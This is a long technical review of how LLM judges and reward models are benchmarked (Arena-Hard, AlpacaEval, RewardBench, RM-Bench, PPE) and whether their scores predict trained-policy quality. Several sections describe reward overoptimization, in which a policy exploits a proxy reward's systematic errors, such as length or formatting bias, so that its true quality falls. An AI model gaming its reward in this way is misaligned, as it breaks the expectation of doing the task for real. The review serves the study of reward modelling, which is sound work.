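In every case, Arena-Hard scores rose by half or more and world knowledge fell slightly. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Only the Magpie model became much safer. These experiments cover one model size, one preference dataset and mainly one algorithm, so they do not show that preference training always reduces world knowledge.

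Feuer and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are unsuitable as the main measure of progress. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a test of human preference need not agree with a test of knowledge. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's but at only 0.40 with those of HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. Chatbot Arena's human votes also matched HELM only moderately, at 0.68. The judge therefore reproduced people's preferences fairly well, but gave even less weight than people did to what HELM measures.

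Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, had warned about this in 2023. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on only about 3,000 conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.7 to 6.0, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 35% to 37%. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, and recommended reporting results from both kinds of test.

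Later papers have often done so. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), for example, compares DPO with a new method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The DPO setting with the best AlpacaEval win rate reached 64.5%, against 63.4% for the new method, but scored 1.5% lower on a set of general tests.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

The second version of Arena-Hard, released in April 2025, has 500 new technical prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, stronger reference models, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The stronger references were needed because a current leading model would beat the old one, GPT-4 from March 2023, on almost every prompt, leaving little room to measure improvement.

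Academic researchers have been slow to switch because they mostly train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and want to compare their results with earlier ones. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the first version of Arena-Hard, with a judge from November 2023. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which came out the same month as that paper, reports results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, as the SimPO paper did two years earlier.

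Papers also use the name AlpacaEval for different tests. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses the 805 instructions but compares responses with those of text-davinci-003, the reference from AlpacaFarm, and uses GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 as evaluators. The 64.5% for DPO in the 2025 paper is a win rate against the model before preference training. Neither paper's win rates can be compared with SimPO's 72.4%, which is a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. Even the official version 2 recommends two judge configurations. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that the default agrees with people 65.7% of the time and uses the other configuration, which agrees with them more often.

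The choice of judge can change a score more than the choice of training method. Meng and colleagues graded their MT-Bench answers with both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The Mistral model trained with SimPO scored 7.3 under GPT-4 and 6.0 under GPT-4 Turbo, a difference of 1.3. Under GPT-4, the scores of all nine preference methods they tested were within 0.7 of one another. SimPO scored highest under GPT-4 Turbo, but two other methods beat it under GPT-4.

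Win rates also depend on the judge. On AlpacaEval, Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 33% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28% with Claude 3 Opus and 46% when it judged itself. But all three judges ranked the five models that Dubois and colleagues tested in the same order, so the judges' bias toward their own style affected the gaps between models more than the ranking.

Arena-Hard's rankings depended more on the judge. Li and colleagues compared them with Chatbot Arena's using an average over all pairs of models, where a pair counts as 1 if both rankings confidently put it in the same order and −1 if they put it in opposite orders. The score was 91% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 85% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and about 66% with Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 70B. Combining the two best judges raised it only to 91.5% but reduced the advantage that GPT-4 Turbo gave to OpenAI's models. To correct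 for length and formatting, the team added style control, which is similar to AlpacaEval's correction.

A judge can match the crowd's ranking and still be bad at finding errors. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's prompt was 57% accurate overall, not much better than guessing, and its accuracy ranged from 51% to 75% across subjects.

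Developers often train newer judges specifically for the task. *FairJudge* (2026) lists early examples such as JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus. Many of the latest judges write a critique before they choose, and their training rewards them for choosing the response that people preferred. With only two options, a judge can choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human-written ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge in 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made these comparisons, and it agreed with the team's own labels on about 92% of a small sample.

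*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) trained judges on 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. A second model learned from the critiques which points a good assessment should cover. The judge earned extra reward for covering those points correctly, but only when it also chose the right response. On all seven of the team's tests, these judges did better than judges trained on verdicts alone.

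## RewardBench and its successor, tests of the reward model

A low win rate can show that a policy is bad, but not why. The fault could lie in the reward model, the training prompts, the KL penalty or the software. Testing the reward model by itself excludes the other factors. It also takes much less compute, because it doesn't require training a policy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 8 minutes to complete RewardBench 2, the main test of this kind.

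Researchers used to test reward models on pairs set aside from existing preference datasets. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out that accuracy on Anthropic's dialogues or OpenAI's summaries levels off between 60% and 70% because annotators often disagree, and that newer datasets such as UltraFeedback have no test set. In March 2024 the team, mostly at Ai2, released RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models, with a public leaderboard.

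### How RewardBench works

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and the metric is pairwise accuracy. To avoid the noise in ordinary preference data, the team looked for pairs with a checkable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug in the other. A perfect reward model should therefore score close to 100%.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
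|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or graded highly | From a weaker model, or graded lower |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Usually looks good but follows a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers one that only sounds dangerous | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a correct solution written by a person | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution written by a model |

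The final score is the average of the sections, with code and mathematics counting equally within Reasoning. The original version also included older preference test sets at half weight. Later results usually leave them out, which raises scores. ArmoRM, an early leader with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 with the older sets and 90.8 without them.

Some pairs contain clues unrelated to quality. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the chosen solutions and language models wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model could do well by recognising human writing. In one part of Chat, GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the chosen responses and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote all the rejected ones. Most leading reward models scored above 90% on Chat from the beginning.

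### From 83% to 98% in sixteen months

The table gives the average of the four sections, without the older test sets.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Starling-RM-34B | 82.7 |
| Mid-2024 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 |
| October 2024 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 |
| October 2024 | The same model, retrained on cleaned data | 94.3 |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 |
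| July 2025 | Experimental version of the same model | 97.8 |

Starling-RM-34B ranked first in Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement. The first Skywork model later achieved a higher overall score, and about three quarters of the gain over Starling came from the Chat Hard category, where the score rose from 57.2 to 91.4.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, achieved this mainly by choosing better training data, selecting about 80,000 preference pairs from 378,000 public ones. The same Gemma model trained on a widely used mixture of 700,000 pairs scored only 88.1 overall and 71.7 on Chat Hard. The selected data included 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected responses look well written but contain specific errors, which is close to what Chat Hard tests.

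The team also used RewardBench to compare eight loss functions. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8, followed by two others at 93.7 and 93.6. Sampling error on the average is about half a point, so the test can't show which of the three is best. Choosing a method by its test score also fits the model to the test, even if no test pair is in the training data.

Copied test prompts don't explain the high scores, though contamination was a more obvious explanation. Ai2 told the Skywork team that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. A language model had written them and may have seen the test prompts in its own training. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed these prompts and retrained, both their models' scores rose by about half a point. The 700,000-pair mixture matched more RewardBench prompts than the Skywork data did (800 against 673) but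 gave lower scores. The cleaned data still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, but removing the matching training prompts made almost no difference.

The team reached 96.8 in the same month with further filtering. They did not release that model because they could not tell whether the score came from overfitting or a better reward signal.

### RM-Bench and RMB

Two other benchmarks from October 2024 address weaknesses in RewardBench. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can ignore style. GPT-4o wrote both responses to most prompts, so a reward model could not pick the correct one by recognizing which model wrote it. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct answer mentions quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version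 of the wrong answer 4.66.

Each of the roughly 1,300 prompts has a chosen and a rejected response, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing each chosen version with each rejected one gives nine results per prompt, which the benchmark groups by which response has the more elaborate style.

- Easy accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the correct response is more elaborate.
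- Normal accuracy covers the three in which both have the same style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong response is more elaborate.

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the highest average, 70.1%, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics it was right only 28.4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, with 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it apparently favored plainer responses. Either model would score higher on a test where the correct responses were in the style it favored, and RewardBench does not control for this.

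*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is broader, covering more than 49 real-world scenarios, and adds a best-of-N task, in which the reward model has to pick the best of several responses. This is closer to how developers use reward models than comparing a single pair is. But LLM judges decided which responses were better, so RMB measures agreement with those judges and inherits their biases.

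### RewardBench 2

Ai2 released a successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. It was designed to be harder and to avoid reusing prompts from other benchmarks. About 70% of the prompts are real requests to chatbots, mostly from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share. The team used classifiers and manual inspection to choose about 3,000 prompts, checked them for overlap with 20 common benchmarks, and cut them to 1,865.

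| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | How the team settled the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule, and people checked the quality |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check |
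| Safety | 450 | Complying with a request that the model should refuse | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different request | Set by how the responses were produced |
| Ties | 102 | Not being one of several correct answers | Manual check |

In every category except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing gets 25%. The responses come from 20 models and some human writers. The variety matters because the team found that reward models slightly prefer text from the language model they were built on.

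Some labels are less reliable than others. For Factuality, the team only spot-checked the two judges' verdicts. The team dropped about 30% of the items because the judges disagreed, and these probably included many of the difficult ones. Some of the errors are artificial because the team told models to insert subtle mistakes. Reward models spotted these more easily than mistakes models made naturally.

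For precise instruction following, all four responses come from the same model. If they came from different models, a weak response that followed the instruction could be compared with an excellent one that broke it, and it would be unclear which was better.

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. The Ties score combines two conditions: every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose "red" gets 3.0, "violet" gets 2.5, the other correct answers fall in between, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, "brown", gets 2.2. The reward model meets the first condition but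 fails the second, because the gap is 0.3 and the spread is 0.5. In training, that reward would favor "red" over "violet" more strongly than "violet" over "brown".

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. The small domains also make the average noisier. Its sampling error is a little over 1 point, and eight of the leading models in Malik and colleagues' table score between 75.3 and 76.7, so their order means little.

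The table shows some of the leading scores from 2025, with one of the 2024 Skywork models for comparison.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 73.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 40.3 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 70.5 |
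| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 93.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

RewardBench 2 also tested LMUnit, Gemini and Claude as LLM judges, prompting each in two ways and keeping the better result. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the best reward model in mathematics but 18 points lower on Focus, so the average score is a poor guide for a developer who needs a reward model for one kind of task.

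### Why scores fell by 20 points

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Harder material is one reason, but switching from pairs to sets of four responses would lower scores even without it. To pick the best of four, a reward model has to get three comparisons right. If it is right on 90% of pairs and the three comparisons are independent, it will succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time.

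The three comparisons are not fully independent, because they all involve the same correct response. A reward model that scores that response much too low can get all three wrong, so its errors are concentrated in fewer prompts. If every score contains a normally distributed error with the same variance, the figure is 78%. The change of format could therefore account for 12 to 17 points of the drop for such a model.

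The table below applies the calculation from the 73% example to real models. The third column is the RewardBench score cubed. The scores come from Malik and colleagues and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | RewardBench | Expected from the format | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| Ai2's reward model built on Tülu 3 8B | 85.9 | 63.4 | 68.0 |
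| Ai2's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 73.9 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 83.9 | 75.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 |

The format is enough to explain the whole drop for the first four models. The last three, which are specialized reward models from other teams, did 7 to 10 points worse than expected. Overfitting to RewardBench would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because the new domains are hard for every model. INF-ORM, for example, scored 95% on the old material but only 42% on precise instructions, which lowered its average.

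Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for outside models than for their own. They took this as another sign of overfitting, a hint that outside developers had tuned their models to the first version. They give no correlation for the outside models. For 17 of their own models it is 0.97, or 0.90 without the three that they deliberately trained on reversed labels. For the eight outside reward models whose scores on both versions appear in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, it is 0.84. The difference is weak evidence of overfitting because these eight all scored between 89 and 95 on RewardBench, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even without overfitting.

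Three of Ai2's reward models allow a more controlled comparison because they differ only in their preference data. All three start from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and use the same training settings.

| Preference data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 78.8 | 60.0 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 |
| Both | 85.9 | 68.0 |

Adding the Tülu data to the Skywork data lowered the RewardBench score and raised the RewardBench 2 score. A developer relying on the older test would have left the Tülu data out. The differences are small but have a plausible explanation. Across Malik and colleagues' experiments, the Skywork data helped most with Focus and Safety, which resemble sections of RewardBench, while the Tülu data helped with Factuality, which RewardBench does not test separately.

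Results on other benchmarks also suggest that high RewardBench scores overstated progress. The 2025 Skywork paper compares 31 open reward models and finds that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with gains on other tests. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 7.6 points below the cleaned Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on RewardBench, but averaged 67.7 to the Skywork model's 67.4 on the paper's six other tests, which include RM-Bench, RMB and RewardBench 2. The top of the RewardBench leaderboard also had little variety, as 16 of the 20 highest-scoring open models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

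### How quickly the newer tests filled up

Reward models soon scored much higher on the new tests. In July 2025, nine months after RM-Bench appeared, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model averaged 92.8% on it, and an experimental version averaged 96.0%. On the hard comparisons, the experimental version scored 93.5%, while the earlier model with the highest average had scored 46.6%. The experimental version also scored 89.3 on RMB, compared with 73.8 for GPT-4o.

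The Skywork team trained the main model on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People labeled a small part of the data, and language models labeled more of it, using the human labels as examples. In a small trial, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Annotators improved the reward model by 3.2 points when they had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools, compared with 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses.

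The main model beat all earlier open reward models on all seven benchmarks the team used. That is better evidence of real progress than a top score on RewardBench alone, although most of these benchmarks test similar skills.

On RewardBench 2, the experimental version scored 86.5 overall. It scored 99.2 on Focus and 97.3 on Safety, so a third of the benchmark had almost no room for improvement within weeks of its release. The most room was in precise instruction following, where it scored 67.8. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, part of a database of AI tests, lists results for 188 models and classifies the benchmark as not saturated.

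## Whether reward-model scores predict the trained model

Developers compare reward models to find the one that will train the best policy. They can test this directly by training a policy with each candidate and judging the results, but this is expensive. A benchmark score can replace that test only if it predicts the trained policy's quality, called downstream performance. Researchers have reported correlations between accuracy, the usual benchmark score, and downstream performance ranging from below zero to 0.87.

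### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization takes many human comparisons, because researchers have to judge the policy repeatedly during training. To avoid collecting these comparisons, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth.

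1. The starting policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as chosen. This produced 100,000 preference pairs.
2. The team fitted new reward models, called proxies, to 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.
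4. They scored the optimized policy's responses with the gold model.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The team found a formula for each method, in which d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy:

Best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-N sampling peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. The KL distance of best-of-N sampling is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so this peak comes at an N of about 150. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000.

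Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could improve for longer before its gold score fell. More preference pairs also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiment did not produce an explicit law for the number of pairs. It also cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model.

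In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so KL distance is a good measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare the two. Adding a KL penalty made PPO stop earlier without improving the gold score at any given distance, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

The experiment also gave a first hint that a reward model's test results predict its usefulness. Proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs led to similar gold scores under best-of-1,000 sampling, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. The team considered this weak evidence. The gold model is also easier for the proxies to approximate than human judgment is, because it has the same architecture and may share some of their errors.

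### Ninety pairs of reward models

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of experiment to test whether pairwise accuracy predicts how much the policy improves. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different percentage of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model in turn, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's responses and the share of the possible gold-score improvement achieved by training the policy on the proxy. If training on the gold model raises the gold score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the share is 75%.

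The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Proxy reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

A proxy's errors follow patterns, such as a bias toward long responses, and optimization exploits them, so accuracy alone does not determine the result. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell sharply for some combinations and hardly at all for others with similar accuracy. Accuracy would determine the result if the errors were independent random noise and both the noise and the true rewards were normally distributed. A policy optimized against a proxy with 75% accuracy would then gain half of what the proxy's score suggests, and with 90% accuracy about nine tenths, and the true reward would never fall.

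The best pairs for testing also depended on the optimization method. Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the chosen response was among the best available and the rejected one was average. Comparisons between average and poor responses were more useful for best-of-N sampling. PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model must distinguish good responses from very good ones. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation for PPO, from 0.64 to 0.67.

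### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Neither experiment involved human judgments of the trained policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected such judgments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It has 12 metrics and 12 domains, divided between two kinds of data.

- The human preference data consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compared responses from 20 leading models. The team divided them into seven domains, such as hard prompts and mathematics, and computed seven metrics. These include pairwise accuracy, the rank correlation between the reward model's ordering of the 20 models and the voters' ordering, and several measures of confidence.
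- The correctness data consists of 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from one language model. The five metrics include pairwise accuracy and the quality of the response that the reward model picks as the number of candidates grows. On a coding test, many reward models picked worse responses as the number approached 32, which is overoptimization on a small scale.

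To find out which metrics matter, the team trained a policy with each of nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the chosen one in a preference pair, and the rejected one came from a random position in the ranking. The team then trained Llama on each set of pairs with DPO and entered the nine policies in Chatbot Arena. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 blind votes on these policies and a few unmodified models.

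The table compares the resulting ratings with two of the metrics, measured on hard prompts. The ratings have a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation over 20 models | Policy's Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
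| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leader on RewardBench at the time. Across the nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena ratings.

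Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Rank correlation over 20 models predicted almost nothing. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ordered the 20 models better than any other reward model in the table but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. This can happen because errors on single pairs average out when the goal is to rank models. A reward model that prefers the better model's response only 55% of the time will almost certainly rank the two models correctly after 1,000 comparisons, but in training it would mislabel 45% of the preference pairs. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, which announced the benchmark, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models.

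A reward model's scores in its weakest domains predicted the trained model's performance better than its average score did, and giving those domains more weight raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues think this is because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

With only nine reward models, the observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also picked accuracy after trying many metrics on the same nine models, which tends to inflate the correlation of the chosen metric. The experiment used a single starting policy and only DPO, which trains on responses written in advance. A policy trained with PPO generates new responses throughout training, so it has more chances to produce ones that the reward model scores wrongly.

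### Best-of-16 sampling and PPO on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-N sampling and PPO. For best-of-N sampling, a version of Tülu 3 8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven common benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models rated the responses, and the team scored the highest-rated response to each prompt. These benchmark results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. Factuality was the most predictive domain, while Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven benchmarks tests those skills directly.

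For the second test, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but among those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, a higher benchmark score brought almost no benefit, and the trained policies all scored close to the DPO version.

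The plateau may partly reflect the team's choice to report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, across several training settings. A reward model that led to a collapse late in training could get the same score as one that did not. This might not matter to a developer who can test checkpoints often, but it would matter to one who trains for a fixed time.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores fell well below the plateau. The largest losses came when the reward model and the policy had different starting points. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 than those built on Tülu 3 8B, but often failed to improve the Tülu policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the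 ones used in PPO. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty, but the gap remained. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

### Equal accuracy, different spread

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO and similar algorithms also use the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes a strong response half the time and a weak one half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the three responses as follows.

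| | Strong | Weak | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward model B | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

Reward models A and B both have 100% accuracy and the same range of scores. Under A, the policy's average reward is 0.5, so the strong response has an advantage of 0.5. Under B, the average is 0.95, so the advantage is 0.05. In a simple model with one adjustable number per response, one training step of the same size raises the strong response's probability from 50% to 62% under A and to 51% under B. Reaching any given probability takes about ten times as many small steps under B.

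With a KL penalty, the two reward models also lead to different final policies. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, the strong response has a probability of more than 99.9% under A and 73% under B. But best-of-N sampling would select the same responses with either reward model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The proof uses reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. In the example, it is 0.25 for A and 0.0025 for B. As this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the variance, however accurate the reward model is.

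To test this, they trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B and treated scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, and put all six on a common scale. The sixth had perfect accuracy, and its scores had a variance of 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracies of 59–66% on the policy's responses. The true reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones.

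Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses correlated at −0.51, which was negative partly because the six included a reward model that the team had designed to be accurate but ineffective. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

Accuracy still matters in Razin and colleagues' results. When training continued for longer, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and could fall. High variance speeds up learning even when the scores are wrong, in which case the policy learns the wrong behaviour. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward.

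Variance also depends on the policy. If a different policy often wrote gibberish, reward model B would separate its responses well. In the second experiment, the best of the four reward models changed with the policy, although their RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. A leaderboard with one score per reward model cannot show this dependence on the policy.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can also amplify noise, would remove the difference between A and B on this prompt.

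### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ordering equally, although some have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same Princeton group, sorts errors by their effect on the policy.

An error in the reward model's score for a response is usually harmless if the score is still below the policy's current average reward, because training still makes the response less likely. If the average is 0.5, scoring a bad response 0.1 instead of −0.8 hardly matters, even if this ranks it above a slightly better response that scores −0.2. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

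Some reward-model errors even help training. In one of the team's simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. The policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best response, 9% for the mediocre one and 90% for the rest, so its average reward is −0.82. Training pushes each response by its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average), which is 0.018 for the best response and 0.146 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response's probability therefore grows much faster and soon dominates. As the average approaches 0.8, the best response's advantage shrinks to 0.2 and progress almost stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, this slowdown doesn't occur and the policy moves straight toward the best response.

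The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful. A reward model that scores a common but bad response at 0.8 can slow training, even if it correctly scores the best response at 1.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust pairwise accuracy. Their harm-aware version does not count an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models, each with 13 reward models, and again treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The adjusted metric usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations for all versions stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The analysis explains why accuracy can fail, but it has not yet produced a reliable metric for developers.

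### Right choices for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three tests. They used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

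The judges' explanations differed more than their choices. In one illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The better response is sympathetic, but a judge picks it because it uses bullet points. This choice counts as correct when accuracy is measured, but a policy trained with that judge would learn to write lists. On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with written human feedback, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had a faulty explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

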